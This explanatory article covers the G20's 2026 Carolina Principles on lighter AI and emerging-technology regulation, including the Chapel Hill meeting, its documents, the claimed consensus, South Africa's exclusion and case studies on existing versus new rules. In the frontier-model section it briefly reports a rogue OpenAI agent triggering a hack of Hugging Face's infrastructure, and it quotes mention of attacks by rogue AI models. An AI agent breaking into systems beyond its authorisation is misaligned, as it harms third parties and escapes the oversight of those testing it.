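# The G20's September 2026 agreement on lighter AI regulation (the Carolina Principles)

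## The G20 and the Chapel Hill meeting

The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies (2026) are a four-page, non-binding statement on how governments should treat new technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI). Ministers of the G20, a forum of large economies, endorsed them on 2 September 2026 at the end of a two-day meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The United States had proposed the text. Its main idea on regulation is that governments should apply existing rules to a new technology, write new ones only where the old ones fall short, and consider the benefits people lose when adoption comes late.

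*US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, called the outcome a win for the Trump administration and Silicon Valley. Washington gained the agreement of governments that seldom follow its lead on technology, including China, Russia and the European Union. The administration had been pressing the EU to ease its digital rules, using tariffs among other means. *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*, an Indian Express report that draws on Reuters, noted that nearly all of the biggest AI companies are American. These companies want less regulation around the world or a hand in writing it, because government requirements could delay their new models or force changes to them, and so cut into profits. A G20 endorsement can do rather little by itself, which limits the value of the win.

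### What the G20 is and how it works

The G20 brings together 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers, and heads of government have met as the G20 since the 2008 financial crisis. Its members account for 85 per cent of world output and 75 per cent of international trade, according to *G20* (2026) in the Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

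The G20 has no headquarters or staff. It decides by consensus, so a text passes without a vote if no participant objects, and it need not be signed. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that G20 agreements lack the force of international law and depend on each state's political will to carry them out. Gustavo Romero and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment likewise write in *The G20 Agenda Is Shifting from the Global South to America First* (2025) that the G20 "is not an implementing body"; members work out shared positions there and then pursue them through national policy or through formal institutions such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank.

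The method has worked best in emergencies. During the financial crisis, members injected more than $4 trillion into markets and set up the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. Elizabeth Sidiropoulos, who heads the South African Institute of International Affairs, writes in *The U.S. G20 Presidency* (2025) that South Africa's review of the forum's first twenty years found a lack of follow-through on commitments outside immediate crises.

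The G20 has no permanent staff, so it relies on its presidency, which passes to a different member each year. The presidency puts together the agenda "in consultation with other members", according to the G20's official site under South Africa, and works with a "troika" of the past, present and next hosts for continuity. It also runs the meetings and draws up the guest list. These powers give the host considerable discretion. By 2025 the G20 had 22 working groups, three task forces and 13 engagement groups, through which outsiders such as trade unions and scientists take part. The United States planned for four working groups. It invited Poland as a guest, left out South Africa, a full member, and broke with long practice by not inviting the heads of the IMF and the World Bank to the leaders' summit.

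Most of the year's work takes place below the level of leaders. Each leader appoints a personal negotiator, called a "sherpa". According to SAIIA, Sidiropoulos's institute, finance ministries lead one track of work and the sherpas lead the other, and in both tracks officials from the relevant ministries meet in working groups. Ministers then meet to settle texts in their own field, which go to the summit. Leaders can adopt a ministerial text, mention it in their own declaration or leave it out.

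The next step for the Carolina Principles is formal adoption at the leaders' summit. A calendar from the Stimson Center (2026), a Washington think tank, lists two sherpa meetings between Chapel Hill and the summit, on 1 and 2 October and in Miami on 11 and 12 December. Leaders meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a resort in Miami. President Donald Trump's family owns the resort (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026).

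### The American agenda for 2026

The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025, days after it had boycotted the Johannesburg summit. Two days later, *America Welcomes a New G20*, by Secretary of State Marco Rubio (2025), set out three themes for the year: removing regulatory burdens, affordable and secure energy supplies, and innovation in new technologies. The wording had softened a little by the first sherpa meeting, held in Washington in mid-December. A State Department statement quoted by the South Asian Herald referred to "limiting" regulatory burdens. Each theme had its own working group, and a fourth group covered trade.

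James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations lists climate change, debt, development, inequality and sustainability among the topics that Washington dropped from the agenda. The administration argued that the G20 stays relevant only if it keeps to the core economic questions that first brought leaders together, and Lindsay allows that this may be right. Romero and Patrick also accept that expansion had strained the forum's coherence, but they worried that the host would press its own preferences so hard that little common purpose would survive.

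The Chapel Hill meeting combined the first and third themes, since it was about new technologies and its best-known product concerns how lightly to regulate them. It came in the middle of a run of ministerial meetings. According to the timeline in the G20 Research Group's *Road to the 2026 Miami Summit* (2026), finance ministers met in Asheville, also in North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September, energy ministers in Houston in mid-September, trade ministers in Milwaukee at the end of that month and foreign ministers in Atlanta at the end of October. The papers from Milwaukee include a chair's statement, which a presidency can issue in its own name without every member's assent. Consensus is harder to get, which is partly why the American hosts made so much of it in September.

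The Department of Commerce, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, directed by Michael Kratsios, hosted the meeting. According to *Lutnick to host Altman, Huang at G20 Innovation Ministerial in Chapel Hill* (Allen, 2026), the programme gave the first day to technology and digital ministers and the second to commerce and trade ministers. In a speech on the first morning, Kratsios urged delegates to adopt the principles, and Lutnick announced the endorsement at the close of the second day.

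Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke by video on 1 September. Musk criticised European regulation, while Hassabis asked governments to set up safety tests. The investor David Sacks also spoke that day, according to ABC11's *G20 Innovation Ministerial talks spotlight AI, data centers* (2026). On the second day, Lutnick was scheduled to interview Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia on stage, and Anthropic expected its co-founder Tom Brown to address the ministers too.

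### Earlier positions on AI

The G20 had agreed on AI once before. In June 2019, under Japan's presidency, ministers for trade and the digital economy attached a set of AI Principles to their joint statement. In that annex, the G20 (2019) "supports" five principles for the people and organisations that build and run AI systems, but uses the weaker phrase "takes note of" for five recommendations to governments. The principles cover inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. Under the more specific ones, people harmed by an AI system's decision should be able to learn what factors lay behind it and challenge it. Developers and operators should keep their data and decisions traceable and manage risk at every phase of a system's life.

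The 2019 principles thus concern how AI developers and operators should behave, whereas in 2026 ministers wrote mostly about how governments should make room for technology. The word "safety", which appears in the heading of a 2019 principle, does not occur in the Carolina Principles, although "secure", "trustworthy" and "appropriate risk management" do. But the 2019 recommendations already included testing AI in controlled environments and revising regulation to encourage innovation. Ministers did not withdraw the 2019 text in Chapel Hill, and they acknowledged it in two of the new documents, though not in the Carolina Principles themselves.

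The more recent precedent dates from February 2025, when the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at an international summit in Paris. About sixty countries signed it, including China and India. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Nineteen months later, the United States presented its own text, and governments that had signed the Paris declaration joined it.

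### The documents from Chapel Hill

Four texts came out of the meeting, and news reports tended to concentrate on the first.

| Document | Who makes the undertaking | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Carolina Principles | Ministers | 24 clauses in three parts, following a technology from research to everyday use |
| Ministerial Statement | Ministers | Six "pillars", the first of which summarises the Carolina Principles |
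| AI Prosperity Objectives | Ministers | Nine aims on AI skills and training |
| AI Prosperity Compact | Companies and institutions that choose to sign | A one-page pledge on training and hiring |

The Carolina Principles apply to "emerging technologies" in general and never mention AI by name. The first part, on discovery, covers research funding, including public investment that draws in private capital, simpler grant applications, routes from laboratory to market, and the sharing of results from projects that funders have stopped. In the second part, on commercialisation, ministers aim to offer regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials with some rules relaxed for a limited time), speed up permits for pilot projects, pay some innovators by results, and use government purchasing to create early markets. The third part, on adoption, contains the clauses that made the news, about existing rules,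 new rules and the downsides of delay. It also covers digital infrastructure, training and voluntary international cooperation. Only about ten of the 24 clauses concern regulation or permits, so "lighter AI regulation" is a poor description of the whole document, though it fits the part that drew attention.

The longer document, the G20's Innovation Ministerial Statement (2026), has six pillars, which the U.S. Department of Commerce presented as shared principles in *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The five pillars after the one on regulation contain no budgets, numerical targets or deadlines. They use verbs such as "recognize", which makes no commitment, "aim to" and "seek to", and occasionally "will".

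The pillar on public services has some of the firmer language. Ministers "will pursue practical measures" to buy, adapt and spread AI in fields such as health care, education, transport and disaster management. They plan to pick promising uses, pilot them, measure each pilot against its own criteria and expand those that bring the most benefit. They also aim to improve what such projects depend on, including good data, computing power, trained officials and "transparent institutional accountability".

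Ministers seek to support retraining and lifelong learning, expand apprenticeships and technical education, and introduce age-appropriate AI teaching in schools. They describe AI as a tool that augments workers. The 2019 recommendations went further on the risk to jobs, and included support for people "affected by displacement" and talks between governments, employers and workers. The 2026 statement has no equivalent, only a general promise to prepare workers for "AI-driven transitions".

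Ministers settled least on copyright. AI companies train their models on vast numbers of books, articles and images, and many authors and publishers want a say in this use and payment for it. Ministers recognised the importance of "fair and appropriate remuneration". They also named two opposing legal approaches. Prior and express consent requires a developer to ask first, while exceptions to copyright allow some uses without permission. Ministers left the choice to each member's own legal processes and will continue to study the question. Governments on either side of the dispute could accept that wording without changing their positions.

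The standards pillar is mainly about trade. Ministers affirm that technical standards and regulations should not create unnecessary obstacles to trade, and they see a use for AI in comparing countries' standards so that manufacturers need not repeat the same tests for each market. They encourage access to secure and trustworthy AI models and better ways of measuring what AI does. They also let consumers in a free market decide which AI models suit them best, which is striking for a forum that includes China.

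Ministers seek to share non-sensitive data on global production capacity voluntarily, so that governments and firms can spot supply chain disruptions early. They also want more diverse sources of supply in strategic sectors. And they seek to identify and address "unnecessary" barriers, including slow permits, forced technology transfers and laws that require companies to keep data inside a country. The effect of this last aim depends on which barriers count as unnecessary, since a government that has such a law presumably thinks it necessary.

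The two remaining documents add detail to the pillar on skills. The G20's *AI Prosperity Objectives* lists nine things ministers "will seek to" do. They include creating recognised credentials for AI skills, opening high-performance computers to students through industry-funded doctorates and internships, and supporting training programmes that may promise a job at the end. Another is to promote clear communication about the use of AI in the workplace. According to the document, companies and research institutions support these objectives through the Compact.

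The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) is a form with an opening paragraph on AI's economic promise and a blank line for the name of the organisation that "pledges to put workers at the heart of this AI-driven transformation". A signatory supports the objectives, agrees to invest in training "on a voluntary basis" and seeks to expand hiring. The form sets no spending amount, number of trainees or date, and contains no provision for signatories to report what they have done. The published version names no company, so it is unclear who, if anyone, has signed.

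## What it means that all 20 members agreed

The Carolina Principles contain no names, only a reference to "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill". The claim that everyone agreed comes from Howard Lutnick, who told reporters at the close that "we had all 20 countries agree", according to IANS, an Indian news agency. The number is about right, but not all the members are countries, one full member was not invited, and agreement in the G20 commits a government to rather little.

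### Counting to 20

The G20 has 21 members, made up of 19 countries and two unions. Without South Africa there were 20, so Lutnick's figure is consistent with a count of members. The total was also 20 at the finance ministers' meeting in Asheville, which ended the day before. *China dissents as Bessent says 19 finance ministers agree* (Hussein, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted 19 members in favour of a passage on cheap exports and one, China, against.

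Counting Poland, the guest, there were 21 delegations, which matches the 21 "countries" in The Korea Times' *Korea's science minister attends G20 Innovation Ministerial event* (2026). ABC11's *G20 Innovation Ministerial brings global leaders to NC; here's what to know* (2026) gave the expected attendance as 19 countries and two regions. This could mean 18 member countries, Poland and the two unions, or it could repeat the usual description of the G20. The Bulgarian report *Г-20 постигнаха консенсус по глобалната технологична политика*, from Dnes.bg, counted 20 states and unions, presumably without the guest.

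No official list of delegations appears to be public. Government and press accounts together place at least 15 members in Chapel Hill: the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey, Argentina, Brazil, the European Union and the African Union. For Australia, Canada, Indonesia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, the evidence is mostly the totals and Lutnick's statement. That is decent evidence, since a government wrongly counted as agreeing would have had good reason to complain.

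The phrase "who assembled in Chapel Hill" limits the claim to those who attended. G20 ministers have not always written this way. The G20 (2016) draft from Shanghai opened with "We, the trade ministers of the G20, met". But the Asheville text also refers to ministers "who assembled", and the G20 (2025) declaration on research, issued under South Africa's presidency, came from ministers of "members and invited countries present in Tshwane". The Carolina Principles leave out the invited countries, so on a plain reading Poland is not among their supporters.

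The wording probably also helped other governments, because they could agree to the text without speaking for South Africa or accepting that it had left the G20. This is an inference, as no negotiator has publicly explained the wording.

### South Africa's exclusion

Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave the American reasons in December 2025. He wrote that South Africa's economy had dropped out of the world's 20 largest because of heavy regulation, racial quotas and corruption. He accused its government of racism and of tolerating violence against Afrikaners, a white minority. He also accused South Africa of ignoring American objections to consensus texts, blocking American contributions and exposing US officials' personal details while it chaired the G20. Poland, he wrote, had earned its "rightful place in the G20" through growth.

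In New York in September 2026, South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, called claims of genocide in South Africa fake news and said he was disappointed that other G20 countries had not defended the country (SABC News, 2026). He said South Africa would not turn up uninvited or press others to boycott, but was ready to take part if the United States changed its mind.

This is consistent with South Africa still being a member that was not invited, and so is Rubio's wording. He withheld an invitation "during our presidency" and promised South Africa a seat once it had changed course. The U.S. Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026) from Asheville lists Poland as a guest, alongside the Netherlands, Singapore, Qatar, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, so Poland has not replaced South Africa as a member. The exclusion is still serious, and SAIIA's *South Africa's Exclusion from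 the G20* calls it unprecedented.

South Africa's absence also affects how much the agreement of "all" members means, because the host had chosen who could attend and object. It is unknown whether South Africa would have objected to the Carolina Principles. Yuyuan Tantian's *Why China Regrets That This G20 Meeting Failed to Issue a Communiqué* (2026) quotes China's foreign ministry, which said that same week, in a comment on Asheville, that the G20 should rest on "consensus and equal participation". China still joined the Chapel Hill consensus, even though South Africa was not there.

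### Nobody seems to have signed

The word "signed" comes from the first day, when Rozen and Whittington of Reuters reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told journalists that China signed the principles. Kratsios did not give them a copy, and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to their questions.

The published text has no signatures. It says the G20 ministers "support" the principles, and the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote that they "reached consensus", so Kratsios was probably using "signed" loosely to mean "agreed". Eastmoney's *科技部部长阴和俊率团赴美国出席2026年二十国集团创新部长级会议* (2026), a Chinese report on Science Minister Yin Hejun's trip, supports his claim of an agreement, describing a consensus on policy principles for AI and emerging technologies. It appeared at about 3 a.m. Chapel Hill time on 2 September, many hours before Lutnick's announcement, so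 delegates had probably settled the principles on the first day or earlier. The report does not mention a signing or the name "Carolina Principles".

| Step | What happens | Where the Carolina Principles stand |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No participant objects | Lutnick announced it on 2 September |
| Endorsement by ministers | Ministers back a text in their own field | Ministers "support" the principles |
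| Signature | A representative signs for a government | The published text shows none |
| Adoption by leaders | Heads of state and government take up the text | Still to come, at the December summit |

The principles are not legally binding, and signatures would not have changed that. The Paris declaration of 2025 was signed, and it is not binding either. Governments create legal duties for one another when they mean to, usually in a treaty. The ministers in Chapel Hill wrote "we aim to" above each of their three lists, which suggests that they did not intend to create any.

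### What a non-binding text can and cannot do

The principles cannot change a statute or stop a parliament from passing one. The EU can keep enforcing its AI law. The text contains no deadlines, no request for progress reports and no penalty for a government that ignores it.

Politicians and negotiators can quote the agreement in arguments over AI regulation. A minister who opposes a new AI bill can now point out that the government has promised to consider the benefits people lose through delay. American negotiators can make the same point to EU officials, who can reply by quoting another sentence, in which ministers call on members to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty".

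Agreed wording also tends to return in later texts. In their longer statement, the G20 ministers already aim to build "sovereign policy frameworks informed by" the Carolina Principles, and they also acknowledge the AI Principles from 2019. In Asheville, finance ministers reaffirmed an exchange-rate commitment from April 2021 in one short sentence, without arguing for it again. If leaders adopt the Carolina Principles, future hosts will have wording they can reuse, and a government that wants to drop it will have to explain why.

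Press summaries can go further than the text, and they may matter as much politically. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* reported a call to refrain from regulation that would hinder innovation. Eastland, in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, described a call to avoid new regulators. The clauses are milder, and a government can support them and still have an AI law. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, presented the country's AI Basic Act to the meeting, according to *배경훈 부총리, G20 혁신 장관회의 참석…AI·과학기술 협력 논의* (안, 2026).

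### Room for every government

Lutnick said that politics had complicated the talks. He told reporters that governments sometimes stay out of a consensus "to make a point", but that this time they had kept to the topics under discussion. This is the host's account, and no draft or record of the negotiations is public to check it against. Kratsios offered a more useful clue when he said, in remarks also reported by IANS, that the principles can be applied "within any legal system". A text that fits the legal systems of China, Russia, the EU and the United States cannot require any of them to change much.

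Several phrases make this possible.

The Carolina Principles use the phrase "where appropriate" four times, including in the clause on using existing sector-specific rules, which is the centre of the American argument. They don't specify who judges what is appropriate, so each government will decide for itself. The EU can say that rules for medicine or aviation are appropriate for some uses of AI and insufficient for others.

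In the introduction, ministers recognise members' different legal frameworks and "unique national circumstances" and conclude that the principles "should be applied in a flexible manner". This flexibility applies to all 24 clauses. In the longer statement they add "different levels of development", which suits members such as India and the African Union that want technology and training more than a debate about deregulation.

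Both documents contain the same sentence on **sovereignty**, which calls for members to make their own policy. It is hard to think of a member that would object to that. TASS's *G20 discusses conditions for innovation, personnel training at meeting* quotes this sentence first from the ministers' statement, before one on the benefits of AI, which suggests that the Russian state agency thought it important. The sentence also suits Washington, because it leaves international bodies with "discussions" and no authority. The EU can cite it to defend its digital rules, which the US is pressing it to loosen.

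The principles uphold "members' commitments" to "fundamental freedoms", which means whatever each member has already promised. They add no new commitment, and neither document contains the words "human rights". So although "fundamental freedoms" sounds like a European or American request, China and Russia could accept the sentence without giving up much.

"Trustworthy" occurs three times in the principles and more often in the statement, while "human-centric" occurs only in the statement. Both words are in the first article of the EU's AI Act, so European ministers could recognise their own vocabulary. China could recognise its own too. According to Eastmoney, Yin told the meeting that China stresses a "people-centred" approach to AI. The EU tends to connect the idea with individual rights, while Yin connected it with building AI capacity and closing the digital divide. Ministers did not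 define either word, and they might well not have reached agreement if they had.

The statement puts two rival approaches side by side. Ministers say that "sector-specific, risk-based approaches" can support good policy. Washington prefers sector-specific rules, while the EU's AI Act is risk-based, setting stricter duties for riskier uses.

### What members said afterwards

The members' own accounts give few reasons for agreeing. China's commerce ministry sent a vice-minister, Jiang Chenghua, who argued for multilateralism, open-source AI and the United Nations as the main channel for setting standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Neither the principles nor the statement mentions open source or the United Nations, so China agreed to a text that omits two of its stated aims but does not rule them out.

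Judging from Asianet Newsable's *India at G20 Innovation Ministers' Meet; Six-Pillar Pact Reached*, India's ministry of electronics and IT largely repeated the American press release. It said more about side meetings, where the Indian minister, Jitin Prasada, encouraged American investment in India's chip programme and offered Indian digital public services to African countries. Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, spoke of using AI for growth and prosperity, according to Jiji Press. The British government published the G20 statement as "agreed by the G20 ministers who met in North Carolina" and added no comment. No Canadian account of the decision has been found.

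Henna Virkkunen, who leads on technology at the European Commission, told Eastland that the EU wanted to boost innovation, but that governments also needed to prepare together for new threats such as the recent attacks by rogue AI models. "It's not easy to agree among so many different countries," she added. The EU supported the Carolina Principles even though they include no joint preparation for such threats.

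### Why China agreed in Chapel Hill but not in Asheville

China could have withheld its consent. In Asheville it objected to four paragraphs of the finance ministers' text, and the United States had to publish a chair's statement instead of a consensus communiqué. *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville* (Kirton, 2026) lists the disputed passages, including those on "non-market policies" that worsen trade imbalances, on the debts of poorer countries, many of them owed to China, and on safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz.

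In Asheville, the other ministers agreed that countries should "eliminate" non-market policies and that those with large trade surpluses should remove distortions, wording clearly aimed at China. In Chapel Hill, ministers "seek to identify and address" barriers to trade, including practices that "may affect fair market competition". China could read that as describing American export controls.

Other motives are possible, but they are inferred, and the wording is better evidence. It let each of these governments agree without giving up a policy it already had. President Xi Jinping was due to meet Donald Trump in Washington later that month, and Beijing may have wanted a friendly result beforehand, but any such wish did not keep China from dissenting in Asheville. The EU, facing American tariffs, may have decided that refusing would do it more harm than supporting a text that did not change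 its laws.

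## Existing rules first, and the question of new regulators

Four clauses in the third part of the Carolina Principles deal with the choice between old rules and new ones. Ministers wrote them as separate aims, but together they amount to a procedure that a government could follow when a new technology arrives:

1. Find the sector-specific rules that already cover the use, and apply them where appropriate. These are rules for one field, such as medicine or aviation, which that field's own regulator enforces.
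2. Ask whether existing law deals adequately with what is new about the technology.
3. If it does not, write a new rule for the gap, without repeating protections that people already have.
4. If the old rules half fit, let the regulator work out how companies can comply, and then keep that route stable and predictable.
5. Revise old rules once experience shows that they no longer suit the technology in use.

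The reasoning is that new technologies resemble one another more than people suppose. Michael Kratsios told the delegates that governments should not treat each one "as a first-of-its-kind policy problem", according to Rozen and Whittington. In their introduction, ministers make the point more mildly, recommending learning from how mature technologies developed under earlier policies.

This approach still allows for rules. Kratsios told G7 technology ministers in Montréal in December 2025 that complete deregulation would keep AI from delivering its full benefits, because wide adoption depends on public trust. Fox News' *White House official presses allies to free AI from innovation-killing regulations* also quotes him calling for "smart, sector-specific regulations" that fit each country's priorities.

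Ministers recommend applying old rules through "sector-specific" frameworks, but they refer to the much wider category of "existing legal frameworks" when they ask whether a gap remains. This makes the test for new rules stricter. IANS (2026) reported that David Sacks, an outside adviser to President Trump on AI, gave the meeting a list of laws that already apply to AI, including those on fraud, discrimination, privacy, defective products, copyright and non-consensual imagery. A government following the procedure would have to check all of these before concluding that something was missing.

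### Delivery drones

Kratsios gave large-scale drone delivery as one example of a technology that did need new rules. He said aviation regulators had not designed the existing ones for it, IANS reported at the end of the meeting. The American experience with drones shows how the procedure works when everyone agrees that existing rules leave a gap.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, began regulating commercial drones with its existing rules. Its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) dates the first exemptions for commercial drone operators to 2014. Two years later, the agency issued Part 107, a general rule for small drones. It has also certified seven drone operators under Part 135, which it wrote for small airlines and charter companies.

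Part 107 normally requires someone on the ground to keep the drone in sight. That suits a photographer filming a roof, but a delivery company would need a person to follow every parcel. Companies could ask the FAA for individual exemptions, a system that greatly limited commercial flights, according to Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*. By June 2021 the agency had recognised that Part 107 could no longer support the industry's growth and had set up a committee to work on a replacement for such flights, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* recounts. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

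In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Operators would need certificates, and drones would have to identify themselves remotely and be able to detect and avoid other aircraft. This is close to what ministers had in mind, because the rule covers a use that the old rules could not handle, the rest of aviation law stays in place, and the same regulator enforces both.

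Under the proposal, drones would have the right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, except near airports, in busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The pilot of an old light aircraft would therefore have to buy new equipment or give way to drones. Ray writes that many commenters objected, and that some thought the variation from place to place would confuse pilots. The principle of writing rules only for the gap offers little help with such conflicts, since a new user of the sky affects everyone already in it.

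It has also taken a long time. More than five years after setting up its committee, the FAA has still not issued the final rule. Its deadline is 7 December 2026, and the text has been with the White House office that reviews regulations since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Part of the latest delay was deliberate. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said at an event that the secretary wanted to avoid tying the rule to one technology or protecting the companies already in the market, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. Keller Cliffton, who runs the delivery company Zipline, warned at the same event that investors stay away when they cannot tell what the rules will be.

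Both had a point that ministers also made. Ministers want new routes to be "clear, stable, transparent", as Cliffton asked, and they want regulators to revise requirements as technology changes, which is easier if the original rule is not too specific. Companies have no rule to follow while a regulator takes time to get it right.

### An AI diagnostic tool

Medical devices are probably the best case for relying on existing rules. In the United States, software intended to diagnose disease generally counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it whether or not it contains AI, and asks for more evidence where a mistake could do more harm.

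In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first such device to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. The supporting study covered 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The program correctly identified 87.4 per cent of those with more than mild disease and 89.5 per cent of those without it.

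Nothing similar was on the market, so the FDA could not compare the program with an approved product. It used an existing route for new types of device with low to moderate risk, and attached conditions that later devices of the same type must also meet. Congress did not need to pass an AI law first. The people judging the evidence knew what happens to a patient whose eye disease goes unnoticed, and how that compares with an unnecessary visit to a specialist. A general AI regulator would have had to hire or borrow such people.

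The old law fit AI software badly in one respect. Legislators wrote it for products that change little after approval, and a significant change can require a new application, but developers often want to retrain and improve AI software. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so the developer can make those changes without applying again. Ministers recommend this kind of revision, a limited amendment to a law that otherwise works.

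The answer is less clear for a general chatbot. Whether American law regulates a product as a medical device depends heavily on what its maker intends it for. A general chatbot that is not marketed for diagnosis can fall outside that law, even though many people describe their symptoms to it and act on its replies. A government might extend device law to cover such chatbots, leave them to consumer protection and product liability law, or decide that a doctor's advice and a chatbot's conversation are too different for the same rules. The Carolina Principles are compatible with all of these choices.

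Too many rules are also a risk. In the EU, a diagnostic tool can fall under both medical device law and the AI Act, so the manufacturer may have to show twice that it has managed the same risk. Ministers had this sort of overlap in mind when they wrote that new rules should not duplicate existing protections.

### A frontier model before anyone puts it to use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Once a bank uses it to assess loans or a hospital uses it to sort patients, the regulators of banks and hospitals can apply their own rules. But some risks arise before the model has a particular use, while the developer is training, testing or releasing it.

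Shortly before the ministers met, a rogue OpenAI agent (a program that acts with little human supervision) triggered a hack that compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters that the incident had added to concerns about how closely leading AI companies monitor tests of their own products. No medical, aviation or banking regulator is responsible for supervising such tests.

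The procedure's first step is difficult to apply here because ministers recommend sector-specific rules to govern the "use" of emerging technologies, and this case involves no use to govern. More general laws do apply, so the victim of a hack can sue and prosecutors can bring charges under computer crime laws. But computer crime laws usually depend on what a person knew or intended, which makes them hard to apply when the developer did not want the agent to break in anywhere. These general laws also mostly take effect after the damage, and they do not in themselves oblige a company to test a model before releasing it.

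Whether existing rules are enough depends on what a government expects to go wrong. Under the Carolina Principles, a government that believes lawsuits and lost customers will make developers careful enough can rely on them alone. One that fears damage too large or too quick for courts to remedy can also pass a law on the models themselves.

In practice, the United States has treated these models as a special case, though without a general law. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* reported in June 2026 that President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework under which companies share certain advanced models with the government. Officials may get access for up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). Sam Altman confirmed to Axios in Chapel Hill that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra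 model, and said of the voluntary process, "But we of course did it." The government has also used compulsion, imposing export controls in June that temporarily barred foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Eastland reported.

These measures apply to a model whatever its eventual use, so Washington accepts, at least in practice, that sector regulators do not cover everything. Its voluntary review is easy to reconcile with the Carolina Principles because it is not regulation. It fits less well with the ministers' wish for transparent and predictable routes, because the White House does not plan to publish the framework. Small developers therefore cannot read in advance what the reviewers will look for, and the public cannot tell what a review has established.

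Virkkunen told Axios that the EU was preparing a similar framework for testing models before deployment and giving trusted partners access to them, and was discussing the matter with G7 countries. She thought the American and European approaches were less "black and white" than the debate suggested, because American lawsuits and state laws often address the same concerns as European legislation. The Carolina Principles omit the safety tests that Hassabis requested, and a member that introduced such tests would have to justify them as a response to something new.

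### Who judges what is novel and adequate

In the drone case, the regulator, the industry and Congress all agreed that the old rules were insufficient. There is no such agreement on frontier models, and that case shows how much the procedure depends on the words "novel" and "adequately". Ministers did not define either word or say whether a regulator, a parliament or a court should decide.

Almost any harm from AI can be described as old or new. Using a chatbot to trick a pensioner out of savings is an old kind of fraud, and Sacks would presumably say that fraud law covers it. But a program that can hold a million such conversations at once could also be described as a new problem. The same law would apply, but it would be harder to enforce because police can investigate only a limited number of frauds.

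The word "adequately" matters because a law can address a risk poorly. Suppose a company's AI system wrongly rejects a job applicant. Discrimination law may give the applicant a right to sue, but that right is of little use if nobody can find out how the system reached its decision. Under the wording of the Carolina Principles, a government could call the existing law inadequate and require companies to keep records.

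The longer Ministerial Statement leaves the word out of its summary of the principles, where the G20 ministers would focus new regulation on considerations "that existing frameworks cannot address". Read literally, this sets a higher bar for new regulation, since discrimination law does address the applicant's problem to some extent. Some press accounts used the shorter wording, including the one in MeriTalk, an American outlet that covers government technology. The word may have been dropped only to shorten the sentence, and neither text is binding. Still, the statement gives opponents of a new AI law a stronger argument than the principles do.

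Starting with existing rules also puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a new one, since they must show that the existing rules fall short. This burden is reasonable when regulators have long experience of a field. It is harder to meet when the companies concerned hold the evidence, as they often do with tests of unreleased models. A government may need a disclosure rule before it can find out whether it needs any others.

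The clause on revising old rules could support either tightening or loosening them, since requirements "no longer appropriately calibrated" to the technology may be too weak or too strict. But in the Ministerial Statement, ministers mention only the risk that outdated or inflexible rules restrict innovation, which suggests that most of them, or at least the hosts, were thinking about loosening.

### The case for sector rules and the case for horizontal ones

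Ministers gave three reasons for using sector rules: the regulators' expertise, their enforcement tools and their understanding of risks in context. The British government had developed the third reason in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which argued for regulating the use of AI rather than the technology itself, because the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. For example, a chatbot that sorts customer requests for a clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one used in medical diagnosis.

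Enforcement is perhaps an even better reason to start with existing regulators. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that favours stronger control of the industry, has examined what an AI regulator modelled on the FDA would need. Its list includes the FDA's powers to recall products and debar offenders, and the power to write detailed rules, which American agencies generally do after public comment and subject to court review. The institute wants a regulator that can challenge some of the world's biggest companies. A new body would have none of these powers until a legislature granted them, whereas the FDA and the FAA can act now.

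Sacks opposed such a body for another reason. He told the ministers that medicines and aircraft can take years to gain approval, while AI companies release new models every two months. He predicted that an "FDA for AI" would turn into a long queue, like an American driving-licence office. This is a strong objection to making every model wait for a permit, but a weaker one to other rules. Sacks himself said that governments could consider further transparency requirements, disclosures and audits. Those could apply to AI developers whatever field their customers work in.

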